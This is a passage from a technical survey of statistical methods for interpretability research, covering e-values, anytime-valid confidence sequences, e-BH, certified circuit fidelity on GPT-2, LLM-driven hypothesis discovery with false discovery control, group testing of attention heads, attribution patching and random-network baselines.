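Suppose the null hypothesis is that a head's average recovery is at most 0.10. A bettor starts with $1, and each new prompt multiplies this capital by 1 + 2(*x* − 0.10), where *x* is the head's recovery on that prompt, between 0 and 1. A recovery of 0.30 multiplies the capital by 1.4, and one of 0.05 multiplies it by 0.9. If the null hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the bettor can't expect to make money. The capital after any number of prompts is therefore an e-value.

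If the first five recoveries are 0.30, 0.05, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.10, the multipliers are 1.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.6 and 1.0, and the capital grows to $2.62. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that the capital ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20 under the null hypothesis. A researcher can therefore check after every prompt and reject the null as soon as the capital reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false finding. If the same five recoveries kept repeating, the capital would first pass $20 at the 16th prompt, reaching about $25. The Hoeffding p-value described earlier would be 0.61 for those 16 prompts, because it does not use the fact that the scores vary little.

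The bettor can change the size of the bet (the 2 in the formula) after each prompt, as long as they choose it before seeing the next score. Each prompt must also be new, because someone who already knows a head's score on a prompt can win money even when the null hypothesis is true.

E-values are also easy to combine. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, give the example of a first experiment that ends with an e-value of 3, below the rejection threshold of 20. If a second team continues from there and gets 8 on fresh prompts, the product is 24, which passes the threshold. If both teams used the same prompts, the product may not be a valid e-value, but the average, 5.5, still is.

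*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that a bet built from likelihood ratios gives the same test as Abraham Wald's older sequential probability ratio test, except that it has no rule for accepting the null. The paper also shows that tests based on sequential e-values are formally equivalent to methods that statisticians use in clinical trials whose design can change partway through.

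### Benjamini–Hochberg with e-values

For searches over many components, Wang and Ramdas introduced an e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg, called e-BH. It works like the original, except that it sorts the *K* e-values from largest to smallest, and the *k*-th one has to reach a limit of *K*/(0.05 × *k*). Here is an invented example with ten heads:

| Rank | E-value | Limit | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
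| 1 | 250 | 200 | yes |
| 2 | 120 | 100 | yes |
| 3 | 60 | 66.7 | yes |
| 4 | 55 | 50 | yes |
| 5 | 12 | 40 | no |
| 6 to 10 | 3 or less | 33.3 down to 20 | no |

The third head stays even though its e-value is below its own limit, because the fourth head reaches its limit. A Bonferroni correction would keep only the first head, because it would set the limit at 200 for every head.

E-BH controls the false discovery rate however the e-values depend on one another. In the example, all four kept heads have e-values of at least 50. Each false discovery among them adds 1/4 to the false share, and 1/4 is at most 0.05/10 times that head's e-value. The false share is therefore never more than 0.05/10 times the total e-value of all the heads with true null hypotheses. There are at most ten such heads, and each one's e-value averages at most 1, so the false share averages at most 0.05. This holds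 under any kind of dependence because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives the same argument in general form, with a slightly stronger result in which the rate is at most 0.025 if only half the null hypotheses are true.

The e-BH procedure is proven to control the false discovery rate however the tests depend on one another. Ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg has no such proof because a p-value's error guarantee applies only to a fixed threshold, and the procedure's threshold depends on the other p-values. This makes e-BH attractive for testing attention heads, which share prompts and can have opposing effects.

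The protection comes with a large loss of power when a researcher starts from p-values. A standard conversion turns a p-value *p* into the e-value *κp*^(*κ*−1), for some *κ* between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With *κ* = 0.5, a p-value of 0.001 becomes an e-value of only 15.8. In the earlier example with ten p-values, Benjamini–Hochberg kept four heads, but e-BH would keep none after this conversion, whatever the value of *κ*. Wang and Ramdas advise that e-BH is usually no more powerful than Benjamini–Hochberg if the e-values come from p-values. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the false discovery rate of e-BH is often far below the target in practice, so it misses real effects. The advantage of e-BH is greatest when the e-values come directly from bets on a stream of new data.

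### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee applies this kind of betting to patching experiments in a framework called Certified Interventional Fidelity. The researcher states which inputs and interventions the claim covers and chooses a score between 0 and 1. The framework then estimates the average score over those populations of inputs and interventions. For a circuit, the intervention can be restoring a fixed set of heads, and the score is the recovery.

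The choice of interventions can decide the result. Asiaee made reduced versions of a small network that recognises handwritten digits, each keeping only some of the 512 units in one layer. Asiaee tested them by swapping the activity of randomly chosen units between two images and counting how often the full and reduced networks made the same prediction. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best version with 256 units agreed with the full network 99% of the time. When the chance was 50%, it agreed only 69% of the time, and none of the reduced networks could be certified at 90%.

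The framework uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average. Asiaee offers two kinds. The first applies Hoeffding's inequality at every sample size and divides the 5% chance of error among them, giving sample size *n* a share of 0.05 × 6/(*π*²*n*²). At 2,000 samples the interval extends 0.070 on either side of the estimate, compared with 0.030 for an ordinary Hoeffding interval, which is for a researcher who looks only once.

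The second kind of interval comes from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas. The method runs a separate bet against every possible value of the average, and the interval contains the values for which the bet's capital has not reached $20. Values far from the true average are excluded quickly, especially when the scores vary little. In the GPT-2 experiments, these intervals extend about 0.005 on either side at 2,000 samples.

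### What the GPT-2 certificates show

Asiaee tested circuits of different sizes on the indirect-object task, restoring each circuit's heads in the corrupted run. The table gives the number of samples needed to certify that the average recovery is at least 0.90 or 0.95:

| Heads in the circuit | Estimated recovery | 0.90, betting | 0.90, Hoeffding | 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | over 2,000 | 840 |
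| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | over 2,000 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 1,973 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 1,954 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 | 357 |

For the 13-head circuit, betting reduces the number of prompts needed for a 0.90 certificate by a factor of 18. A researcher can therefore attach a valid error rate to a patching result using about 100 prompts.

But all five circuits pass, so the certificate doesn't distinguish between rival localizations. The 3-head circuit contains only name-mover heads, which act last, so restoring them may bring back the answer without the heads that normally feed them. The result supports the claim that these three heads are enough to restore the output under this intervention, but not that the other ten do nothing.

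The small differences in sample size at 0.90 don't help either. Asiaee caps the size of the bets, so even a perfect score raises the capital by only 5% when the value to rule out is 0.90. At that rate, a circuit with perfect recovery would need 62 samples, and all five circuits are fairly close to this minimum.

Asiaee compares two explanations by running both on the same samples and putting a confidence sequence on the difference. For two of the reduced digit networks, the estimated difference was 0.033. The interval extended 0.067 on either side with Hoeffding's method and 0.016 with betting, so only the betting interval excluded zero. The method can show that one circuit recovers more than another, but two circuits with equal recovery would remain tied however many samples the researcher ran.

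### Whether the intervals hold up under repeated checking

Asiaee reports that the betting intervals contained the true value in 93.0% to 100% of runs. The intervals met their stated level in every setting. The 93.0% figure comes from intervals with a stated level of 90%, in a test where Asiaee checked the interval after every 10 samples and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. In the same test, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of runs and the 99% intervals in 99.2%.

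Each figure comes from 500 runs, so the 93.0% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. All the runs used the digit network. The mathematical guarantee holds for any network, but only if the samples are drawn independently from the stated population. Runs on digits can't show whether a set of sentence templates meets that requirement.

### Sampling more where failures are likely

A researcher who finds a failure will often want to test similar cases, but testing more of them makes the plain average misleading. Asiaee draws some samples from the stated population and others from the researcher's own choices, then reweights the scores. Suppose hard cases make up 10% of the population, and 70% of the samples are drawn from that population while 30% come from a sampler that picks only hard cases. Hard cases then make up 0.7 × 10% + 30% = 37% of all samples. Each hard case gets a weight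 of 0.10/0.37, or 0.27, and each easy case gets 0.90/0.63, or 1.43. The weighted average then estimates the average for the stated population. The sampler can use all earlier results, but it must choose each test before seeing its score.

Targeted sampling didn't reduce the median number of samples in Asiaee's experiments, which compared it with plain random sampling on the digit network five times for each of two tasks. To show that a poor reduced network scored below 0.70, random sampling took a median of 88 samples, and a sampler that learned from past failures took 118. To certify a borderline network at 0.90, random sampling took a median of 1,217 samples, and the learning sampler took 3,800. Targeted sampling can still give a researcher more failures to study, and the reweighting keeps those extra failures from biasing the reported average.

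### Scanning many components

All these guarantees cover one component or circuit that the researcher named in advance. For a scan over *K* components, Asiaee's Bonferroni correction raises the capital needed for each one from $20 to 20*K* dollars, or $2,880 for 144 heads. Because capital compounds, a head whose capital grows at a steady rate needs about 2.7 times as many prompts to reach $2,880 as to reach $20.

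Asiaee names e-value control of the false discovery rate as the immediate next step, especially for hierarchical scans. This could substantially reduce the number of prompts needed. If 26 heads pass e-BH together, each needs only 144/(0.05 × 26), or $111, which takes about 1.6 times as many prompts as a single test. The heads can share prompts, and the researcher can stop testing some heads early, as long as each new prompt is a fresh draw. The GPT-2 experiments did not include such a scan. Work on other components has begun. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) cites a workshop poster that covers sparse autoencoder features, using tests that remain valid at any stopping time.

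### Language models that invent their own hypotheses

A researcher scanning heads knows the list of hypotheses. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case, in which a language model makes up hypotheses about another model as it searches. The hypotheses are about patterns in the other model's output, such as whether its recipes for a certain dish are longer in French than in English, or whether it draws cats of a certain colour too often. This search doesn't localize mechanisms, but it has the same statistical problems.

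The researchers at Google DeepMind first measured how reliable such searches are without any correction. They ran five existing methods, from asking the target model to describe its own behaviour to using an agent that logs its research and plans each batch of queries from earlier answers. They checked each claimed pattern on 100 new queries. Averaged over all tasks, the estimated false discovery rates ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95. The rate also depended heavily on the model that ran the search. With one method on the recipe task, it was 0.83 for a Gemini model, 0.75 for a GPT model and 0.08 for a Claude model.

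The simplest correction is to spend half the queries on finding hypotheses and the other half on testing them, then apply e-BH. With a target of 10%, this brought the average rates on text tasks down to 2% or less. On image tasks they ranged from 7% to 19%, which Madras and colleagues think may be due to badly formed hypotheses. The correction also lost an average of 36% of the true discoveries.

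### How DISCO adjusts to the number of hypotheses

One reason for the loss is that e-BH requires the number of hypotheses in advance. With 900 queries in batches of 30, a search could test up to 30 hypotheses, so a single discovery at the 10% level needs an e-value of 300. If the search tests only 12, the threshold based on that count would be 120, but the researcher can't use it because an agent might stop adding hypotheses as soon as a false one happened to do well. The count would then be small when a false e-value was large, and the proof of e-BH, which requires a fixed count, would fail.

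DISCO, Madras and colleagues' method, uses the actual count but limits the information the search gets from its results. In each round, a language model picks a hypothesis, either new or already tested. The system sends a batch of new queries to the target model, calculates a p-value, converts it to an e-value and multiplies that into the hypothesis's running product. When the budget runs out, e-BH selects the discoveries.

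In the experiments, DISCO stopped testing a hypothesis once its e-value reached 50 or after three rounds. When choosing what to test next, the language model received only the range each e-value fell in: below 0.99, between 0.99 and 50, or above 50. It never received the target model's answers. The proof also requires that p-values for true null hypotheses follow a known distribution, and that each answer depends only on its own query.

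Under these conditions, the exact e-value of a false hypothesis is independent of the number of hypotheses tested, given the sequence of ranges. The main remaining danger is that a false hypothesis reaches an e-value of 50. In the experiments, Madras and colleagues put the probability of this at no more than about 4% for text tasks and 2% for image tasks, on average. Their 10% guarantee applies when this doesn't happen, so the bound on the overall false discovery rate is closer to 14% for text tasks and 12% for image tasks.

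The table shows the average number of discoveries per run that held up on new queries, with the estimated false discovery rate in brackets:

| Method | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with a research log, uncorrected | 4.0 (0.27) | 3.5 (0.53) |
| The same agent with e-BH | 3.0 (0.02) | 2.4 (0.10) |
| Repeated testing with e-BH, maximum count | 4.4 (0.01) | 4.1 (0.00) |
| DISCO | 7.1 (0.00) | 6.9 (0.01) |
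| Accept any e-value above a fixed threshold | 7.9 (0.01) | 5.9 (0.01) |

DISCO found more true patterns than the uncorrected agent with the same number of queries. However, its measured false discovery rate was far below the target, and the last method in the table did about as well without correcting for the number of hypotheses. In a simulation where real effects were rare, that method exceeded the target rate while DISCO stayed below it. A search for components is probably more like the simulation, since only a few of many thousands of connections are likely to matter.

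The DISCO figures are averages over two versions. The second version let the language model see exact e-values and the target's answers, which made the guarantee looser. On text tasks it found 5.3 true patterns per run, compared with 8.9 for the first, more restricted version, so the extra information didn't make up for the stricter final threshold.

### What DISCO would need to search components

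A researcher could replace the queries with patched runs and the hypotheses with statements such as "the average recovery of this head is at most 0.10". Several of DISCO's conditions would then be hard to meet.

The components could no longer be tested on the same prompts, because an unusual prompt would affect the results for several heads at once. Each head already needs its own patched run, so separate prompts would add only clean and corrupted runs, but a scan of 144 heads would then take about three times as much compute. Most circuit searches use gradients or exact patching scores from the test prompts to decide where to look next. This search could only use those from a separate set of prompts.

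The need for a known distribution of p-values is another difficulty. A head with a true recovery of 0.02 satisfies the null hypothesis above, but its p-values will tend toward 1 by an amount nobody knows in advance. Madras and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee for such cases, with a bound equal to the target rate plus the maximum number of hypotheses divided by the stopping value. With 30 hypotheses and a stopping value of 50, this adds 60 percentage points. To add only one point for 144 heads, the stopping value would have to be 14,400. They also leave open how to handle searches that reuse data or modify a hypothesis partway through, and a circuit search changes its hypothesis with every connection it removes.

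For a scan of heads, ordinary e-BH is a better choice. The number of heads is known, so researchers can look at every score and redirect the search freely, as long as each new prompt is fresh. DISCO's approach would be more useful when the list is very long and the search will cover only a small part of it. An agent that tests 60 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections would otherwise need e-values 540 times as large.

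### Circuit search by reinforcement learning

Automated circuit searches can change direction far more often than a human researcher can. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained an agent to find circuits by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The agent starts with 3,000 of GPT-2 small's connections, chosen by a gradient-based method similar to attribution patching. At each step it removes either up to 30 connections or every connection leaving one component. It then receives the new faithfulness score, which is 1 if the circuit's next-word probabilities match the full model's and 0 for an empty circuit. The reward rises as the circuit shrinks and falls sharply if faithfulness drops below a target. Khadka trained one agent on 12 behaviours and then applied it to seven others.

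An agent trained this way may find circuits that earn a high reward without capturing the mechanism, so Khadka applied three checks to the seven new behaviours. The first compared the circuits with components that earlier researchers had identified by hand. Six of the behaviours had such components, 44 in total, and the circuits contained 42 of them. The second removed the circuit from the full model, which reduced faithfulness to between −0.05 and 0.04. The third replaced the circuit with an equal number of random connections, which reduced faithfulness to 0.00.

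These checks rule out some failures, but they are fairly easy to pass. The circuits have between 480 and 1,175 connections, and the model has only 156 heads and MLPs. If a circuit touched 90% of those heads and MLPs, it would include about 40 of the 44 known components by chance. Khadka doesn't report what share the circuits touch. Random connections are also a weak comparison, because they rarely form a complete path from input to output. A harder test compared each circuit with the same number of connections from the top of the gradient-based ranking. The agent's circuit was at least as faithful for nine of ten behaviours, so the agent had learned something beyond the ranking.

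None of the checks shows that a circuit is the only good explanation, or the smallest. On the indirect-object task, the agent's circuit had 1,123 connections and a faithfulness of 0.96, while the circuit found by Conmy and colleagues' method had 211 connections and a faithfulness of 0.90. Their method found the smaller circuit for nine of ten behaviours.

For each behaviour, the agent also reuses the 20 pairs of prompts that Khadka generated, measuring faithfulness about 2,500 times before it returns the best of 16 attempts. If the 16 circuits were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be too high by about 1.8 standard errors on average. Sharing prompts makes the errors more alike, which reduces this bias, but it also lets the agent fit its cuts to the quirks of those 20 pairs. Khadka does not describe using separate prompts to score the chosen circuit.

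E-values can certify the finished circuit on new prompts, but they can't correct scores from reused prompts, because the bets are fair only on new data. Certification would add little computation. In Asiaee's experiments, about 100 samples were enough to certify a recovery of 0.90, while the agent uses 2,500 model runs to find each circuit.

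## Testing groups of components at once

Confidence sequences and e-values can reduce the number of prompts each component needs, but a full scan still patches every component separately. If only a few components matter, most of those runs find nothing. Group testing patches many components together, then tests further only within the groups that show an effect.

The idea dates from 1943, when the United States was screening large numbers of conscripts for syphilis. As Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019) recount in *Group Testing*, Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood samples from several men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the pool. A positive result means at least one man has the disease, and in the simplest version the laboratory then tests each of them. If 1% of men have syphilis, about 10.5% of pools of 11 will be positive, so a pool takes about 2.2 tests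 on average instead of 11.

Binary splitting uses each result to choose the next group to test. The researcher starts with a group that must contain an important component and tests half of it. If that half tests positive, the search continues there. If not, an important component must be in the other half, so the search continues in that half instead. The researcher keeps halving the group until one component remains.

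### Three important heads among 144

Suppose exactly three of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matter. There are 144 × 143 × 142 / 6 = 487,344 possible sets of three. A yes-or-no test has two outcomes, so 18 tests can distinguish at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 sets, and 19 tests up to 524,288. No method can always find the right three with fewer than 19 tests, while testing each head separately takes 144.

Binary splitting comes fairly close to this limit. Halving 144 heads down to one takes at most eight tests, so finding all three heads that matter takes at most 24. A researcher who doesn't know how many heads matter also has to test the remaining heads together before each search and once at the end, which raises the maximum to 28.

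Group testing loses its advantage when many components matter. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (Fariha, Nath and Meliou, 2020) gives the rule that testing *N* items one by one is better once about *N*/log₂*N* of them matter. For 144 heads, that threshold is about 20. The published indirect-object circuit has 26 heads, and finding them by binary splitting could take 208 tests, compared with 144 if each head is tested individually. Binary splitting suits connections better. If 68 of 32,000 matter, as in the circuit for completing years, it needs at most about 1,100 tests.

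### Noisy results and losses along a branch

These counts are correct only if every test result is right. A patching result is an average over a sample of prompts, so it can be wrong, and one wrong result makes binary splitting continue in the wrong half. If each of eight tests is right 90% of the time, independently, the search finds the head only 43% of the time. Running each test on three separate batches of prompts and taking the majority result raises this to 80%, but triples the computation.

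More efficient methods treat each result as evidence instead of a final answer. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (2021) uses binary searches designed for unreliable answers, and proves that its procedure needs close to the minimum number of tests in some settings. In *High-dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Group Testing*, Hellsten, Nardi and colleagues (2023) extend group testing to numerical results to find which inputs matter in a function that is resource-intensive to evaluate. They assume that the output changes little when a group contains none of these active inputs, and more when it contains at least one. After each test, their method updates the probability of each possible set of active inputs, then picks the group expected to give the most information.

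Large groups are also noisier than single heads. Aldridge and colleagues mention that negative samples could dilute an infected one until the test misses it, and patching can have a similar problem. Suppose the effect of each unimportant head varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.05, independently of the others, and the effects add up. The total effect of a group of 72 then has a standard deviation of 0.42, so the group needs 72 times as many prompts to match the precision of a single head. At that precision, the eight tests of a binary search take about as many patched runs as testing all 144 heads separately. Group testing therefore saves the most runs when unimportant heads barely affect the output, or when the claim concerns a single prompt, where there is no sampling noise.

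Misses also build up in multi-level searches, whether or not they use binary splitting. If each of three levels would miss 10% of the real components, independently of the other levels, 0.9³ ≈ 73% get through all three and 27% are lost. Keeping the total loss to 10% would require each level to miss no more than about 3.5%. If the levels tend to miss the same components, for example because they share an unusual batch of prompts, a 10% miss rate at each level could produce a total loss as low as 10%.

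### Effects that cancel or add up

Standard group testing assumes that a group responds exactly when it contains an important member. Hellsten and colleagues' method makes a similar assumption, that a result depends only on whether the group contains an active member. These assumptions are reasonable for blood tests, because one infected sample can't cancel another. However, if one attention head raises the recovery by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, a group containing both shows no effect, and the search misses them both. In GPT-2 small, two heads are known to lower the correct name's score on the indirect-object task.

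Random grouping gives some protection. If a researcher divides 144 heads into 12 random groups of 12, a given pair has only an 8% chance of sharing a group, so a second search with new groups will usually separate them. Grouping by layer doesn't offer this protection, because heads in the same layer are always tested together.

Small effects can also add up and cause false positives. Suppose 12 heads each have a recovery of 0.02, and the minimum that counts is 0.10. Together they recover 0.24, so the group responds. Six of them recover 0.12 and also respond. Three of those six recover 0.06 and don't, so binary splitting moves on to the other three, on the assumption that they contain an important head. It tests two of them, gets 0.04, and identifies the last head as important without testing it individually. Patching that head by itself would have shown that its recovery is only 0.02 and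 that the finding is a false localization.

### Backup components and joint effects

Backup components cause both false positives and missed components. Suppose head B takes over when a researcher disables head A. Disabling either head alone changes little, but disabling both removes the model's answer. A group containing both heads therefore tests positive, but once the search puts them in separate halves, neither half does. Binary splitting tests one half and, if the result is negative, attributes the effect to the other. It ends at a head it never tested on its own, which may be neither A nor B, and misses at least one of them. Testing both halves avoids the false positive but still misses A and B.

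Removing a group of components may barely change the model's output if the group leaves out their backups, as with the name-mover heads in the indirect-object circuit. Researchers who suspect backups should also try restoring clean activity in a corrupted run.

Some neurons matter mainly in combination. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared base Llama models with versions trained to follow instructions. They copied the weights of individual heads and neurons from the trained model into the base model, and measured how far each copy restored an internal direction associated with following the instruction. When the task was to write in capital letters, disabling a fairly small set of highly ranked early neurons made performance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. The effects of later neurons were closer to additive.

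Testing neurons one at a time against a cut-off can miss every neuron in such a set. A group search can detect the set, but may lose it when a split leaves too few of its neurons in either half. If the researcher stops splitting at that point and reports the whole group, the report will include any unimportant neurons it contains. But joint effects don't always hide components from individual tests. Sun and colleagues ranked the neurons by individual scores, so the scores were still informative even though no single neuron was decisive.

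### The 2024 comparison of search methods

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of group methods with attribution patching, the gradient-based shortcut. They tested Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One set of tests used single pairs of prompts: a question about which country a city is in, an indirect-object sentence, and two unrelated passages of text. The other averaged results over 120 pairs of indirect-object prompts or 100 pairs that required "a" or "an". The components were neurons or parts of attention heads, counted separately at each token position.

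Their group methods use the size of a group's effect, not a yes-or-no answer, and assume that effects roughly add up:

| Method | How it works | Cost on one prompt pair before checking individual components |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Patches random blocks of 2 to 250 components, then the members of the strongest blocks | One run per block |
| Hierarchical | Puts random blocks inside larger ones and opens the strongest first, splitting each into three | About three runs for each block opened |
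| Subsampling | Patches many random sets, each including any given component with a 1% or 3% chance | As many runs as the researcher chooses |
| Attribution patching | Estimates all effects from gradients | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| AtP* | Corrects attribution patching for two kinds of error | The same, plus less than two forward passes and one backward pass per layer |

For example, testing GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons in blocks of 60 takes 615 runs, plus 60 for each block whose neurons the researcher then tests individually. If ten important neurons are in ten different blocks, finding them takes at least 1,215 runs.

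Subsampling estimates a component's effect as the average effect of the sets that include it minus the average effect of the sets that exclude it. If the components' effects add up, the estimate is correct on average. If pairs of components also interact, the error is the inclusion probability times the sum of the component's interactions with all the others. Smaller sets reduce this error, and Kramár and colleagues found that inclusion probabilities above 3% consistently did worse.

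AtP* makes two corrections. It recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. To find components whose direct and indirect effects cancel, it also repeats the gradient calculation while blocking one layer at a time, then averages the absolute values of the results.

Kramár and colleagues measured the total compute needed to find the components with the largest effects, including a real patch on each candidate to check it. The group methods needed less compute than patching components one by one in random order. Attribution patching needed much less than any of these, and AtP* needed even less. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated passages, so its advantage didn't depend on carefully matched prompts.

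The study doesn't show how often each method produces false findings. Kramár and colleagues left out false positives because the real patches would reveal them. But patches on the same prompts can't reveal which findings are due to luck. The study used single-component patching as its standard, so it also doesn't count components that look unimportant because later ones compensate for them. It didn't test whole layers, where gradient estimates may be less accurate. For those, Kramár and colleagues suggest ordinary patching or, if that takes too much compute, blocks for one pair of prompts and subsampling for many pairs.

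### Limiting what a search has missed

Kramár and colleagues also used subsampling to check what attribution patching had missed. They set aside the 1,024 components that AtP* ranked highest and patched random subsets of the rest. They then tested each remaining component against the null hypothesis that its effect is at least *θ*. This reverses the usual null hypothesis, so rejecting it means the effect is judged to be smaller than *θ*. If they reject it for every remaining component at the 5% level, they can say with 95% confidence that no missed component has an effect of *θ* or more. The smallest *θ* at which they can reject it for every component is the upper limit on the effect of any component the search missed.

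The claim that every component has an effect smaller than *θ* needs no correction for multiple tests, even with thousands of components. If one of them has an effect of *θ* or more, we would make the false claim only if that component's own test wrongly rejected, which happens at most 5% of the time.

In one of the two examples that Kramár and colleagues plotted, the test found the largest missed component fairly early. In the other, no large component had been missed, and the limit kept falling as they patched more subsets. For a set of many prompt pairs, the check took much less compute than patching all 1,024 top components on every pair.

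The limit applies only to the individual effects of components. Small subsets keep the estimates nearly unbiased but make joint effects hard to detect. With an inclusion probability of 1%, two particular components appear together in only one of every 10,000 subsets, so the test would almost never disable both a head and its backup. The test also assumes that the results are roughly normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues suggest a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, as a more reliable alternative that requires more computation.

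### What has changed since 2024

Later work has mainly improved the gradient estimates. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes two newer methods. One averages gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, and the other replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer. Both score all components at once, which makes large studies practical.

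Researchers have also learned more about where attribution patching fails. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) predicts the method's error from how strongly the output curves as activity changes. On the indirect-object task, it predicts large errors for Pythia-410M and small ones for GPT-2. It also tests a correction that includes this curvature and takes at least twice as many backward passes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching with real patching in two robot-control models. In one, the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.946. In the other, attribution patching predicted that one type of input change would have the largest positive effect, but the real patch had a negative effect.

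Estimates can also be too inaccurate to use. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models balance parentheses, went back to activation patching because the circuits found with gradient approximations weren't faithful enough.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses some real patches to correct the estimates for components that aren't patched. On a single prompt, the estimates for many components are wrong in the same direction, so the method patches a small, varied sample, finds the median error and adds it to the remaining estimates. It uses the rest of its patches on the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with patching only the components with the largest estimates, at the same running time.

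A component's errors also tend to recur across prompts, so averaging over more prompts doesn't remove them. When Zhang and colleagues learned each component's typical error from separate prompts, they reduced the error in average effects on a factual task by 75% to 79%. They caution that a circuit may still be unfaithful even if each of its components is scored accurately.

Researchers can check whether components' effects add up by patching the components together and comparing the combined effect with the sum of their separate effects. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) includes this comparison for models made up of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. Its version of attribution patching leaves out both AtP* corrections, so its results can't be used to judge AtP*.

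### Using causal order to choose groups

In ordinary group testing, a result gives information only about the members of the tested group. While looking for the causes of software failures that occur only on some runs, Fariha and colleagues showed how to learn more from each test when the order of events is known.

Their method first compares logs of successful and failed runs to find events that occur in every failure and no success. It then uses the timing of these events to work out which could have caused which. Next, it reruns the program while forcing a group of events to behave as they do in successful runs. If the program still fails, none of those events is a cause. The method can also rule out later events outside the group, for example when one of them disappears but the failure remains.

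The table gives the results for six applications:

| Application | Suspicious events | Events in the causal chain | Interventions using causal order | Ordinary group testing, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Npgsql | 14 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Kafka | 72 | 5 | 17 | 33 |
| Azure Cosmos DB | 64 | 7 | 15 | 42 |
| Network control | 24 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Build and test | 25 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Health reporting | 93 | 10 | 40 | 70 |

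The explanations matched the developers' own. Comparing the actual number of interventions with a worst case favours the new method. But for Kafka, timing alone ruled out 30 of the 72 events before any intervention.

A transformer's design fixes its causal order, so a researcher doesn't have to infer it from logs. For example, neurons in the last layer can't affect the prediction at the final token unless they are at that token's position. In a 15-token prompt, this rules out 14 of every 15 last-layer neurons without any patching.

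The rest of the method is harder to transfer. Fariha and colleagues assume that each failure has a single root cause and a single chain of effects, and they exclude cases where either of two causes is enough to cause the failure. But a transformer can carry information along many parallel paths, and backup heads are alternative causes of the kind they exclude. A researcher who dropped a second path after finding the first could miss these heads.

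### Confirming the results

Group testing reduces the number of patched runs and, if its assumptions hold, can keep misses to a known rate. It doesn't by itself control false localizations, because an unimportant component can pass the early stages by sharing a group with an important one. Suppose three layers of 12 heads each contain one important head per layer. If all three layers pass, the researcher tests all 36 heads, 33 of which don't matter. At the 5% level, about 1.7 of those 33 will pass on average, along with up to three important ones.

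As with other searches, the remedy is to patch each candidate separately on held-out prompts and correct for the number of candidates. But this step can also reject real components. If three earlier levels of testing each missed 10% of the real components that reached them, and this step does the same, the total share of real components lost rises from 27% to 34%.

Testing components separately would reject those that matter only together. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which usually tests one component at a time, from confirmatory patching, which patches many together to check that a proposed circuit includes everything the task needs. A researcher who suspects that several components work together can choose the set in advance and test its combined effect on new prompts as a single hypothesis. A positive result supports a claim about the whole set, but not about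 any one component in it.

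## Experiments on networks whose right answer is known

The proofs for the procedures described so far rest on assumptions that the parts of a neural network may not satisfy. To measure how often a search goes wrong, researchers need to know the right answer in advance, which nobody does for an ordinary trained model. They can instead search a network with random weights, which has no learned mechanism to find, or a network built around a known circuit, and count the reported components that are not part of that circuit.

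### A dead salmon made from a language model

In 2009, a team scanned a dead salmon and applied the standard analysis of the time, even though the fish could not be judging anyone's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any similar result, in which a researcher runs a complete analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism being sought and still gets an explanation.

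The paper gives an example using BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and averaged its activity over the tokens of each sentence. At each layer they calculated the principal components, which are the directions in which these averages vary most, and tested whether each one was correlated with the labels, using an uncorrected 5% threshold. Some passed, which could be mistaken for evidence that parts of the random network track sentiment. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's activity, and it did better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

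Most of these correlations are chance results, as expected when many tests are run without correction. The paper deliberately omits the correction and predicts that they would not survive a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

No correction would remove the probe's result, because it isn't due to chance. A random network still turns different words into different patterns of numbers. "Wonderful" and "dreadful" change the average in different ways, and the probe learns which patterns go with which label. The information about sentiment comes from the words, and the probe extracts it. For the same reason, some of the individual correlations would probably survive a correction with enough sentences. A classifier's ability to read sentiment from BERT's activity therefore doesn't show that BERT computes sentiment.

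### Choosing a comparison system

To catch this mistake, the paper tests findings against computational nulls instead of random guessing. It lists several, and each suits a different claim:

| Comparison system | What it keeps | What a higher score for the real network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the text | Training matters |
| Random layers with trained embeddings (each token's starting numbers) | Also what the model learned about single tokens | The trained layers add something |
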